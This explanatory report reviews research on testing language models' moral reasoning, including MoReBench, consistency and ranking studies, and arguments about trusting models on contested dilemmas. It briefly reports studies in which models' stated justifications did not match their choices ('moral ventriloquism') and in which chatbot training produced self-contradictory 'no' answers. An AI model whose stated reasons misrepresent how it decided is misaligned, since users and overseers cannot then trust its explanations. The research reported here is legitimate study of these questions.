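The researchers would also record each rater's own verdict on the dilemma about a week before the ratings, to see whether the model's lead depends on raters agreeing with its answers. They would randomly label answers as human or machine, or leave them unsigned, so that raters' beliefs about the source didn't depend on the text. Some of the answers should contain a serious moral mistake that specialists with different moral views all recognize, such as ignoring someone the decision would harm. If raters give those answers nearly the same marks as equally well-written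 sound ones, their ratings are a poor guide to moral quality, whoever wrote the advice.

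## Tests of moral reasoning and consistency

A model can earn a high rating by writing well, or reach the right verdict by reacting to a familiar phrase. Researchers have therefore increasingly studied the reasons models give and whether their answers to related questions are consistent.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

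Suppose two models both classify hiding a car's faulty brakes from a buyer as wrong. One model's verdict depends on the danger to the buyer, while the other's depends on the word "hide", which often appears in stories about wrongdoing. Their verdicts will match on every case of dangerous concealment but differ on hiding a birthday present. A test made up of cases like the brakes could not distinguish the two models.

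An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Nobody can check in advance every case such a model would face. Haas and colleagues argue that showing a model to be competent "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

Few studies have tried to show this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical abilities of language models.

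| What the researchers examined | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts matched a reference answer, such as a crowd label | 52 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the model's reasons | 27 |
| Whether the model picked out the morally relevant facts | 23 |
| Whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model recognized that it needed more information | 3 |

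None of the papers tested whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. Nearly all of them also used stories already stripped of irrelevant details. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and then testing it on the rest.

They think that on questions that divide reasonable people, researchers should look for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes a reasonable person might make, instead of looking for one correct verdict. Somebody still has to make a moral judgment about which verdicts and mistakes are reasonable. But people who disagree about whether to tell a white lie can often agree that an answer ignored the person it would hurt.

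### Finding the relevant facts in a story

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also took part in the experiments in which Kilov and colleagues scored five abilities:

1. Identifying the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. Deciding how much each feature matters, by dividing 100 points among them.
3. Explaining why each feature matters.
4. Combining these reasons into an overall judgment.
5. Recognizing what further information would help.

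The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each answered questions about 12 stories from published collections, including Moral Stories, one of Delphi's sources. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about three stories each, and the researchers kept the best human response to each story. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each ability.

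No model did significantly worse than the public on any ability, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. But the models might have seen these stories during training, and the stories made the moral issue obvious. The researchers therefore took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and had a moral philosopher pick the best 12.

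For example, a story might say that a building manager lied to a tenant about a gas leak. A version that doesn't state the lie or the leak might describe the manager's lunch, the color of the hallway and a faint smell near the boiler, then mention that he told a tenant everything was fine, so the reader has to notice that the smell matters.

The table shows how often each model's response would beat the public's at identifying the relevant features. The percentages are converted from the researchers' statistical estimates.

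| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the public at weighing the features of the new stories. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information.

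Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal" and conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. The direction of the change supports them, but the differences are modest, and three of the six models did about as well as the public. The new stories were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so the experiment can't show which caused the change. The human responses also came from different members of the public than before, and most of the raters were now in the United Kingdom instead of North America. Giving the same writers and raters a version of each new story without the clutter would help separate the causes.

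The new experiment also included responses from professional philosophers, which the raters judged no better than the public's on any ability. Philosophers may be no better at everyday dilemmas, or ordinary raters may not recognize a better analysis, which would weaken the whole comparison. On average, about 73 percent of the people judging the same pair chose the same winner, but groups of eight to twelve people choosing at random would reach a little over 60 percent.

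### Philosophers' criteria in MoReBench

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had specialists write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, instead of leaving raters to decide what good reasoning looks like. The 53 specialists had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and about two-thirds had doctorates. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show affection. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

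Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second specialist reviewed every list. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically harmful). A response gains credit by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the friend cooked out of affection | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
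| Weighs honesty against kindness | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Suggests something to say at the table | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Recommends mocking the food | -3 | No | 3 of 3 |

The response earns 7 of 9 points, or 78 out of 100. It could score the same whether it advised eating the meal or politely declining. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had specialists write careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 53 and 55, not a statistically significant difference. The method is therefore better suited to contested cases than counting matches with a majority verdict.

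The 23,018 criteria were too many to mark by hand, so the researchers used GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They chose it after comparing its decisions with those of human specialists. It scored about 76 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that counts both missed criteria and false passes, so individual marks are fairly noisy.

The main results come from 500 of the dilemmas and from models' "thinking traces", the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each model satisfied, for some of the 14 models.

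| Model | Identifying considerations | Clear reasoning | Weighing considerations | Helpful guidance | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

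The models were good at avoiding harmful advice but much weaker at explaining how one consideration affects another. The scoring may explain part of that gap, since a response can avoid a bad recommendation by not addressing the subject. Under the published weights, an empty response would score about 10 out of 100 overall.

Scores on the benchmark were almost unrelated to scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Chiu and colleagues infer that skill in those subjects doesn't carry over to moral reasoning. Another explanation could be that traces vary for reasons other than how well the models reason. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suggest that small models need to write out steps that larger ones can perform without writing them down. Companies such as OpenAI also usually release only a summary of a model's trace, which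 may omit points in the full version.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores look like an example of this. When Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models' open-ended answers to the dilemmas instead of their traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 75.1.

An average of around 50 also looks less poor beside the specialists' own scores. Their careful arguments, about 500 words each, earned only 53 and 55. If those figures are on the 0-to-100 scale that Chiu and colleagues describe, people with philosophical training scored about the same as the average model. A short answer is unlikely to cover 20 or more points that somebody else thought of.

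In a separate set of 150 examples, models had to reason within a named moral theory. They averaged 65.9 percent on Kant's theory of duty and 64.8 percent on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 percent on Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7 percent on Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements that serve each person's interests. Models may therefore give users better advice within some moral traditions than others.

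### Models as the writers of the criteria

Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote an analysis. A good analysis is selective, so leaving out a point doesn't show that the writer was unaware of it. Lazar also worked on the skeptical experiments with cluttered stories, so the objection is partly about what MoReBench measures rather than a general defense of models.

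To compare models directly with the philosophers, the researchers had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. They then used GPT-oss-120b to check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list.

| Model | Philosophers' points captured by the model's list | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
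| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 such points, and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' list. Nearly half of the models' extra points were sound general advice about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting reasons to a conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878).

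Zhu and Lazar then examined the philosophers' wording. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, without requiring one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44 percent of the human criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

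Some of the original criteria were probably too demanding. The philosopher's version sometimes added a word such as "honestly", or required two things where a model's version of the same point required only one. A response that made the basic point would fail the philosopher's criterion but pass the model's.

However, the 44 percent figure comes from the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar considered for the job. A more general criterion is also nearly always easier to meet. For example, a criterion might say that an answer should notice that the patient's daughter depends on his income. If it were rewritten as "considers the effects on family members", an answer that mentions the family in passing but misses the daughter's situation would get full credit. Some models had difficulty noticing such details in the cluttered stories.

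The results for small models raise a more serious doubt. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, fewer than Delphi, yet its list captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. All four small models scored between 81 and 86 percent, overlapping the range for the leading models. Their open-ended answers were clearly worse, by about 10 to 18 points on the original scoring, so the list scores seem to hide a difference between the small and leading models.

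The rewritten criteria have the same problem. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 89.0 under them, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4 and 88.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge and can organize it. It could equally mean that a competent-sounding list of generalities scores well. Many dilemmas involve honesty, other people's feelings, long-term consequences and alternatives to the two obvious options, so a model could mention these every time without understanding the case.

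One way to test Zhu and Lazar's interpretation would be to score each model's list against the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma. If a list about a friend's cooking covered 70 percent of the points about scarce medicine, a score of 89 percent on its own dilemma would be much less impressive. A result of 20 percent would make their interpretation far more convincing.

Zhu and Lazar's reply shows that low MoReBench scores don't prove poor reasoning, but it doesn't show that models reason well. They accept that lists of criteria can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given before it. They also limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and acknowledge that models may still fail in messier settings.

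Newer models don't consistently score higher either. On the original criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4, though Opus models are also larger than Sonnet models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Favoring inaction and answering "no"

If two questions differ only in something morally irrelevant, a competent adviser should answer them the same way, whatever the right answer is. Consistency can therefore be tested without a list of good reasons.

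In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They first gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people representative of the US population. PsyPost reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, and nine set a person's own interests against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

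The models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. On the questions about self-interest, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. For example, the models would be more likely to favor keeping an unpleasant job that helps many people than leaving a pleasant job for it.

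A preference for inaction may be reasonable. Many people, and some moral philosophers, think causing harm is worse than allowing it. An adviser who knows little about someone's life may also have reason to be cautious about recommending drastic steps. But it is hard to see why the appeal of an altruistic choice should depend so heavily on whether it is the status quo.

Cheung and colleagues found a plainer error in their next two studies, which included 474 and 491 people. Most of the models leaned toward "no" whichever way the researchers put a question. For example, if you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem, it is a contradiction to answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping.

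In the study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving the call 30 percent of the time. A consistent model would then answer "yes" to staying 70 percent of the time. If it does so only 36 percent of the time, the gap is 34 points, and anyone who asked both questions would get "no" to both at least 34 percent of the time.

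Blind ratings can't detect whether a model's advice changes with the wording of a question, because each reader sees an answer to only one wording. Both answers might be kind, fluent and well argued, and might earn high marks.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without fine-tuning and CENTAUR, the version trained on psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training produced the biases, at least in Llama. Maier told PsyPost that training a model on people's ratings of its answers is not enough to detect or prevent such problems, and recommended testing directly for inconsistency.

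The four models date from 2024, and companies have since changed their training methods. The study is good evidence that highly rated models of that period could contradict themselves on moral questions, but a current model might be more or less consistent.

### Irrelevant labels and emotional details

Small changes in presentation can also affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences are invalid because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

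Shaw and colleagues (2026) added morally irrelevant emotional details to moral questions put to language models. For instance, a question about keeping a stranger's wallet might mention that the person who found it had just watched a sad film, which should not change the verdict. Zhu and Lazar report that the added details shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

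Zhu and Lazar's summary doesn't name the models or say whether the figure refers to changed verdicts or shifts on a rating scale. A 30 percent change in ratings could leave every verdict unchanged, while a changed verdict in three of ten clear cases would be a serious failure. Either result would be more troubling on clear cases than on contested ones, where a slight influence might reasonably change a close decision.

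Delphi also reacted to changes that didn't matter, while the models in Schröder and colleagues' rewording study missed changes that did. A competent judge has to ignore an irrelevant influence such as the sad film but notice a word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. A test of only one of these abilities can reward a model for rarely changing its judgments or for changing them too easily.

### Ranking moral wrongs without contradiction

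Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's choices could come from any ranking of moral wrongs. Such choices must be transitive, meaning that if a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it also judges disloyalty worse than disrespect. If it instead judges disrespect worse than disloyalty, no assignment of numbers to the three wrongs could produce its choices.

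The researchers used short descriptions of acts that each violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to choose the morally worse act by answering "1" or "2". They did this with six groups of acts, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders. With five models, that made 60 sets of 21 choices.

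Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2", so they didn't have to repeat each question many times. They then checked each set against three standards.

The weakest standard requires the model's judgments to agree with a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version raises that threshold to 90 percent. The third standard allows a mixture of rankings, as if the model were a crowd of people who each had a consistent but different view. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but is evenly split between A and C, it passes the weakest standard but fails the mixture standard, because everyone in the crowd would have to think A is worse than C.

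| Standard | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 13 of 60 |

Across all the models, 36 of the 60 sets met the weakest standard, including ten of GPT-5.2's 12. If a model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would form a ranking only about once in 416 attempts, so the models' choices clearly had some structure.

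However, the structure was often not a moral one. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two acts changed the model's ranking or the contradictions in it. With one group of acts, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. If the researchers had listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that tended to choose whichever act came first could even produce a neat ranking, and reversing the sequence would reverse it.

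Averaging can hide these inconsistencies. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, and four of the five models then seemed to have a coherent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An invented example with two sets shows how averaging can produce a ranking found in neither set.

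| Chance that the model judges | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second set, the cycle is reversed. Yet the averages give a consistent ranking of A, B, C. A study that reports only a model's average moral preferences could therefore describe a ranking that the model never uses.

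Wasson and colleagues point out that passing the test wouldn't prove competence. A program that ranked wrongs alphabetically would never contradict itself. A change of ranking between groups of acts doesn't always count against a model either, because a severe betrayal may be worse than a mild injury. The acts within each group also differed somewhat in severity, and people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every group. That difference alone might put physical care at the top of the ranking and loyalty at the bottom.

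GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, though it gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six groups. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were released within about a month of it and did worse, so a newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. All five models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because the researchers could read the probabilities only before any reasoning began. A model that compared the two acts at length might correct its preference for the first one, or it might write a good argument for whichever act it already favored.

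## Whether agreement on settled cases supports trust on contested ones

Suppose a woman's father has dementia and keeps asking where his wife is. His wife died two years ago, and whenever he hears this he grieves as if for the first time. His daughter doesn't know whether to keep telling him the truth or to say that her mother is out shopping, and informed people disagree about which is right. She is thinking of asking a chatbot, because she has read that language models agree with people on nearly every clear moral question and that readers rate their advice as highly as an ethicist's. Either fact could give her a reason to trust the answer, but only when combined with a further premise.

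### The missing premises

The argument from agreement runs like this:

1. The model gives the same verdict as most people on nearly all settled cases.
2. Most people are right about settled cases.
3. So the model is right about nearly all settled cases.
4. Whatever makes the model right about settled cases also makes it right about contested ones. (The studies do not supply this premise.)
5. So the model is probably right about contested cases.

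Studies of crowd labels and moral ratings support the opening claim for the kinds of case researchers have tested. The claim that most people are right about settled cases is a moral assumption rather than a finding. This assumption seems safe enough for questions such as whether the daughter may empty her father's bank account, but past majorities were just as sure of things that nearly everyone now condemns.

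Agreement on settled cases is much weaker evidence about contested ones, because a model can reach a correct verdict for reasons that would fail elsewhere. In one item from the study by Machidon and colleagues, a driver's excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth is that he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Testing whether an excuse is relevant and testing whether it is immoral will usually give the same verdict, but not when the excuse is innocent and irrelevant. In another item, for example, a dog owner says the dog doesn't need a walk soon because it had one yesterday. The annotators all called this irrelevant, but several models again chose "morally wrong", and one of the smaller models accepted the excuse. The reason a model selects may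 not be how it reached its verdict, so these items illustrate the risk but don't measure it.

The argument from blind ratings has a different gap:

1. Readers who don't know the source rate the model's advice as highly as a thoughtful person's.
2. Readers rate advice highly because it is morally good. (The studies do not supply this premise.)
3. So the model's advice is morally as good as a thoughtful person's.
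4. A thoughtful person's advice on contested cases deserves some trust.
5. So the model's advice on contested cases deserves as much.

This argument at least starts from letters to *The Ethicist*, which resemble the daughter's problem more than the clear-cut items in a benchmark do. But it relies entirely on readers' judgment of the advice. Meincke and colleagues "operationalize advice quality as the perceived usefulness", so in their study good advice is advice that people find useful. They then write that they have established that models can provide high-quality ethical advice. This is true under their definition, but in the ordinary sense of "high-quality" it also requires readers to be good judges of advice.

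People who are good at a task may not be better at advising others on it. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a review which found that people are more likely to follow advice when they think the adviser is an expert. But in a series of experiments with a word-search game, players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers. The researchers could discover this because the game had a score, but there is no such score for moral advice.

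Even a reader with perfect judgment could show only that the model's advice is as good as one thoughtful person's, and another equally thoughtful person might give her the opposite advice.

### Twenty matches in twenty cases

A small calculation with three hypothetical models shows what agreement on settled cases can and can't establish. The weigher judges each case by weighing the moral reasons well. The predictor only works out what most people would say. The guesser picks a verdict at random. Suppose the weigher and the predictor each match people on 95 percent of settled cases, and the guesser on 50 percent.

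The weigher and the predictor each have a chance of 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36, of matching in all 20 cases. The guesser's chance is 0.5 to the 20th power, or about one in a million.

Suppose the daughter doesn't know which of the three her chatbot is, and starts with the probabilities in the table below. After seeing 20 matches, she should multiply each probability by the chance that that chatbot would produce them, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

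| Model | Probability before the test | Chance of 20 matches | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigher | 20% | 0.36 | 25% |
| Predictor | 60% | 0.36 | 75% |
| Guesser | 20% | 0.000001 | almost 0% |

The test has practically ruled out the guesser, but the predictor is still three times as likely as the weigher, just as it was before the test. The weigher's probability rose by five points only because the guesser's 20 points were split between the other two in that same ratio. Even a test with thousands of settled cases would not change the ratio.

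A perfect score might even be evidence that the chatbot is predicting people's judgments rather than weighing reasons. If most people are sometimes wrong, a model that weighs reasons well will sometimes disagree with them. Suppose the weigher matches people 93 percent of the time and the predictor 97 percent. Their chances of matching people on all 20 cases are then about 0.23 and 0.54, so a perfect score would more than double the odds that the chatbot is a predictor rather than a weigher.

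A low score on settled cases is stronger evidence against trusting a model than a high score is for trusting it. A model that matches people 95 percent of the time will miss five or more cases out of 20 only about once in 400 tests, so five misses would be a strong reason to think that the chatbot was neither a weigher nor a predictor.

To tell the weigher from the predictor, researchers need questions on which the two would perform differently, which tests of moral reasoning try to provide. Suppose the weigher detects a morally important fact buried in an unfamiliar story 90 percent of the time, and the predictor 50 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds that a model is the weigher by 1.8, so five straight successes would change them from three to one against to about six to one in favor. But nobody knows the predictor's real rate. A very good predictor of human verdicts might also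 detect the buried fact, because people's verdicts depend on it.

Asking a model for its reasons may not show whether to trust it on contested cases either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that, regardless of size or prompting method, they overwhelmingly used moral language that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral development. In some models, though, the stated justifications did not match the choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up the rhetoric in alignment training, but acknowledges that its evidence for this cause is only correlational.

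The weigher and the predictor would differ most on contested cases, but those have no agreed answer to test them against.

### Using people's judgments to settle their disagreements

The argument from agreement is also somewhat circular. People use their own judgments to establish that the model is reliable, then ask it to settle questions on which those judgments conflict.

Suppose the daughter has a sister, and the two of them and the chatbot all agree on hundreds of moral questions. The daughter leans toward the comforting lie, her sister thinks it's disrespectful, and the chatbot sides with the daughter. The sister can point out that a different chatbot with the same record of agreement might have sided with her instead, so the record can't be a reason to prefer one verdict to the other.

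This kind of circularity is sometimes acceptable. Nobody would trust a thermometer that didn't show boiling water as hotter than ice, yet people use thermometers to settle arguments about which of two rooms is warmer. That is reasonable because physics explains why a liquid that expands between ice and boiling water also expands between a cool room and a warm one. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a language model that agrees with people on settled moral cases would also be right about contested ones. Without one, the circularity is a problem, though good evidence that this kind of reliability carries over would remove most of it.

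Scoring a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts doesn't automatically provide this evidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that existing tests of moral competence still rely on a human standard of correctness, which is a problem when people hold different values. It proposes measuring the structure of a model's values without comparing them to a human baseline. That avoids relying on a disputed standard, but a model's values could be well structured and still be terrible.

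### Clear faces and blurry ones

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) gives the most detailed argument against extending trust from settled cases to contested ones. The paper first presents a good case for the other side. Crowdworkers with no special expertise can label clear photographs of faces, and a system trained on those labels can then identify faces too blurry for any person to recognize. A model trained on clear moral cases might likewise find the right answers to hard ones.

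Schuster and Kilov accept that this could happen but object that we could not know that it had. With face recognition, researchers can blur a photograph they know shows Barack Obama and see whether the system still names him. If it does so reliably but often fails to recognize Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, they have good reason to trust it on a new blurry picture of Obama but not on one of Rudd. With a contested moral question, researchers have no known answer to check the system against, so they cannot tell whether the question is a harder version of something the system has learned or something it never properly learned.

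A model trained on people's moral judgments may be unreliable in types of situations that people in general judge badly. Schuster and Kilov's example is whether a driverless car should endanger old people to protect young ones. If a society worships youth, most of its members may give the same mistaken answer, and a model trained on their answers will learn the mistake. More answers from that society would only reinforce it, because they would reflect the same prejudice. Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think favoring the young is wrong, not that it is wrong. That person would have no more reason to accept the model's verdict than that of a judge they reasonably believed to be biased against the old.

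Their argument shows that a reason for trust is missing, not that the model's verdicts on contested cases are wrong. The premise about independent checks may also be slightly too strong. Some moral questions that once divided people no longer do, so researchers could train a model only on texts from before opinion shifted and check whether its verdicts match the later consensus. This test would be imperfect, since the later consensus could be mistaken and the model might just be extrapolating a trend. It also wouldn't work on the usual chatbots, because their training data includes the later consensus.

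### Choosing a human adviser

But a record on clear cases is also the only basis people have for choosing human advisers. If the daughter asked a friend about her father, she would trust the friend because the friend had been sensible about matters the daughter could judge for herself. She can't check the friend's opinion about the lie any more than the chatbot's. If a good record on clear cases isn't enough, it seems that no one should ever take moral advice.

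This reply answers anyone who thinks the lack of an independent check is enough to disqualify a model, but it doesn't show that the model's record is worth as much as the friend's. The daughter knows much about her friend besides the record. The friend has lost people she loved, has been lied to for her own good, and has the same kind of mind as the daughter. These facts make it likely that whatever makes the friend sensible about easy questions also guides her on hard ones. The case for trusting models lacks this premise, and Delphi's verdicts on roommates and on genocide showed how badly it can fail for a machine.

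The daughter can ask either her friend or a chatbot for reasons, and give either of them more details about her father. An important difference is that a popular chatbot advises millions of people. If her friend has a blind spot, the daughter's other friends may not share it, but a chatbot's blind spot could affect everyone who asks it a similar question.

The comparison also supports less than it seems to, because people don't usually defer to their friends on moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes that deferring to experts is normal in many subjects but seems suspicious in morality. It explains this by likening moral deference to deferring to an epistemic peer, someone in no better position to judge than you are. The daughter would take a pill because a doctor told her to, but if her friend said "lie to him", she would probably want to know why and then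 make up her own mind. A chatbot with a good record might deserve to be heard in the same way, but it wouldn't deserve the doctor's authority.

### Optimists and skeptics

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He argued that a person can learn from only so many books and experiences, while a model "basically knows the Internet". This is a good reason to expect a chatbot to have information that the daughter doesn't, such as what other families have tried, but a weaker reason to expect it to choose correctly between the truth and the lie, because the internet contains good arguments for both. People who have studied such questions for years still disagree about them, so reasoning better than the average person would not show that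 a model's answer is right.

Dillion and colleagues wrote in the preprint of their study of *The Ethicist* that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". They also cited earlier findings that models fit the moral views of non-Western populations less well and can show prejudice. They see models as a possible complement to human expertise, which is easier to defend than the claim that models could replace it. If the daughter also talks to her sister and her father's nurse, the chatbot only has to add something useful to the conversation, rather than be right on its own.

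Gary Marcus, who objected to relying on casual raters, adds that ethical dilemmas typically don't have straightforward right and wrong answers. He can still consistently treat Appiah's judgment as more reliable than a crowd worker's, because one answer can be better than another without being the only right one. It might, for example, take account of how dementia affects memory or of the father's dignity. Marcus's argument removes a reason to think the models' advice is good, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad.

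LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), arguing that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers. Researchers who treat its answers as morally correct are assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and LaCroix and Luccioni think this assumption is seldom justified. Philosophers invented dilemmas like the runaway trolley to bring out tensions between moral theories rather than to provide correct answers.

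This argument is persuasive about contested cases, but it seems too strong if it means that researchers can learn nothing from tests, since a model that advised the daughter to rob her father would be wrong under almost every moral theory. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about values instead of ethics and stating whose values they are. That would make some forms of trust easier to test. If the daughter cares more about her father's comfort than about strict honesty, researchers could measure how well a model applies those priorities to new situations, even if they could never show that the priorities are correct.

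### What different uses require

How much the missing premises matter depends on what the daughter, or anyone else, wants the model to do.

| Use | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting opinion | Estimating how many caregivers would tell the lie | A close match with real polls, including on divisive questions |
| Listing considerations | Pointing out what the daughter may have missed | Few serious omissions in unfamiliar, messy cases |
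| Advising | Recommending the truth or the lie | Better decisions by people who receive the advice than by those who don't |
| Deciding | Choosing what a care home's staff will tell her father | Decisions that are right, or a fair procedure that people have reason to accept |

Predicting people's moral opinions is the easiest use of a model to check, because polls can show what people think even when the moral question has no answer. A model's judgments can correlate highly with people's and still include clear errors, as in the study that Ohio State University summarized, and models do worse on questions that divide people. But these are ordinary measurement problems that better data could solve.

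A list of considerations requires less trust than a verdict does, because the daughter can assess each point herself. If the chatbot mentions that her father may sense that people are hiding something from him, she can judge from her own experience whether this is likely. The high overlap that Zhu and Lazar found between models' and philosophers' lists gives some support for this use, although very general points may have inflated the overlap. The main risk is that the list leaves out a consideration, which she then can't assess. Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, expects AI ethics checkers to become as common as spellcheckers. The analogy works if the checker only flags things for the writer to consider, but not if people expect it to give the right answer, because contested moral questions have no equivalent of a dictionary.

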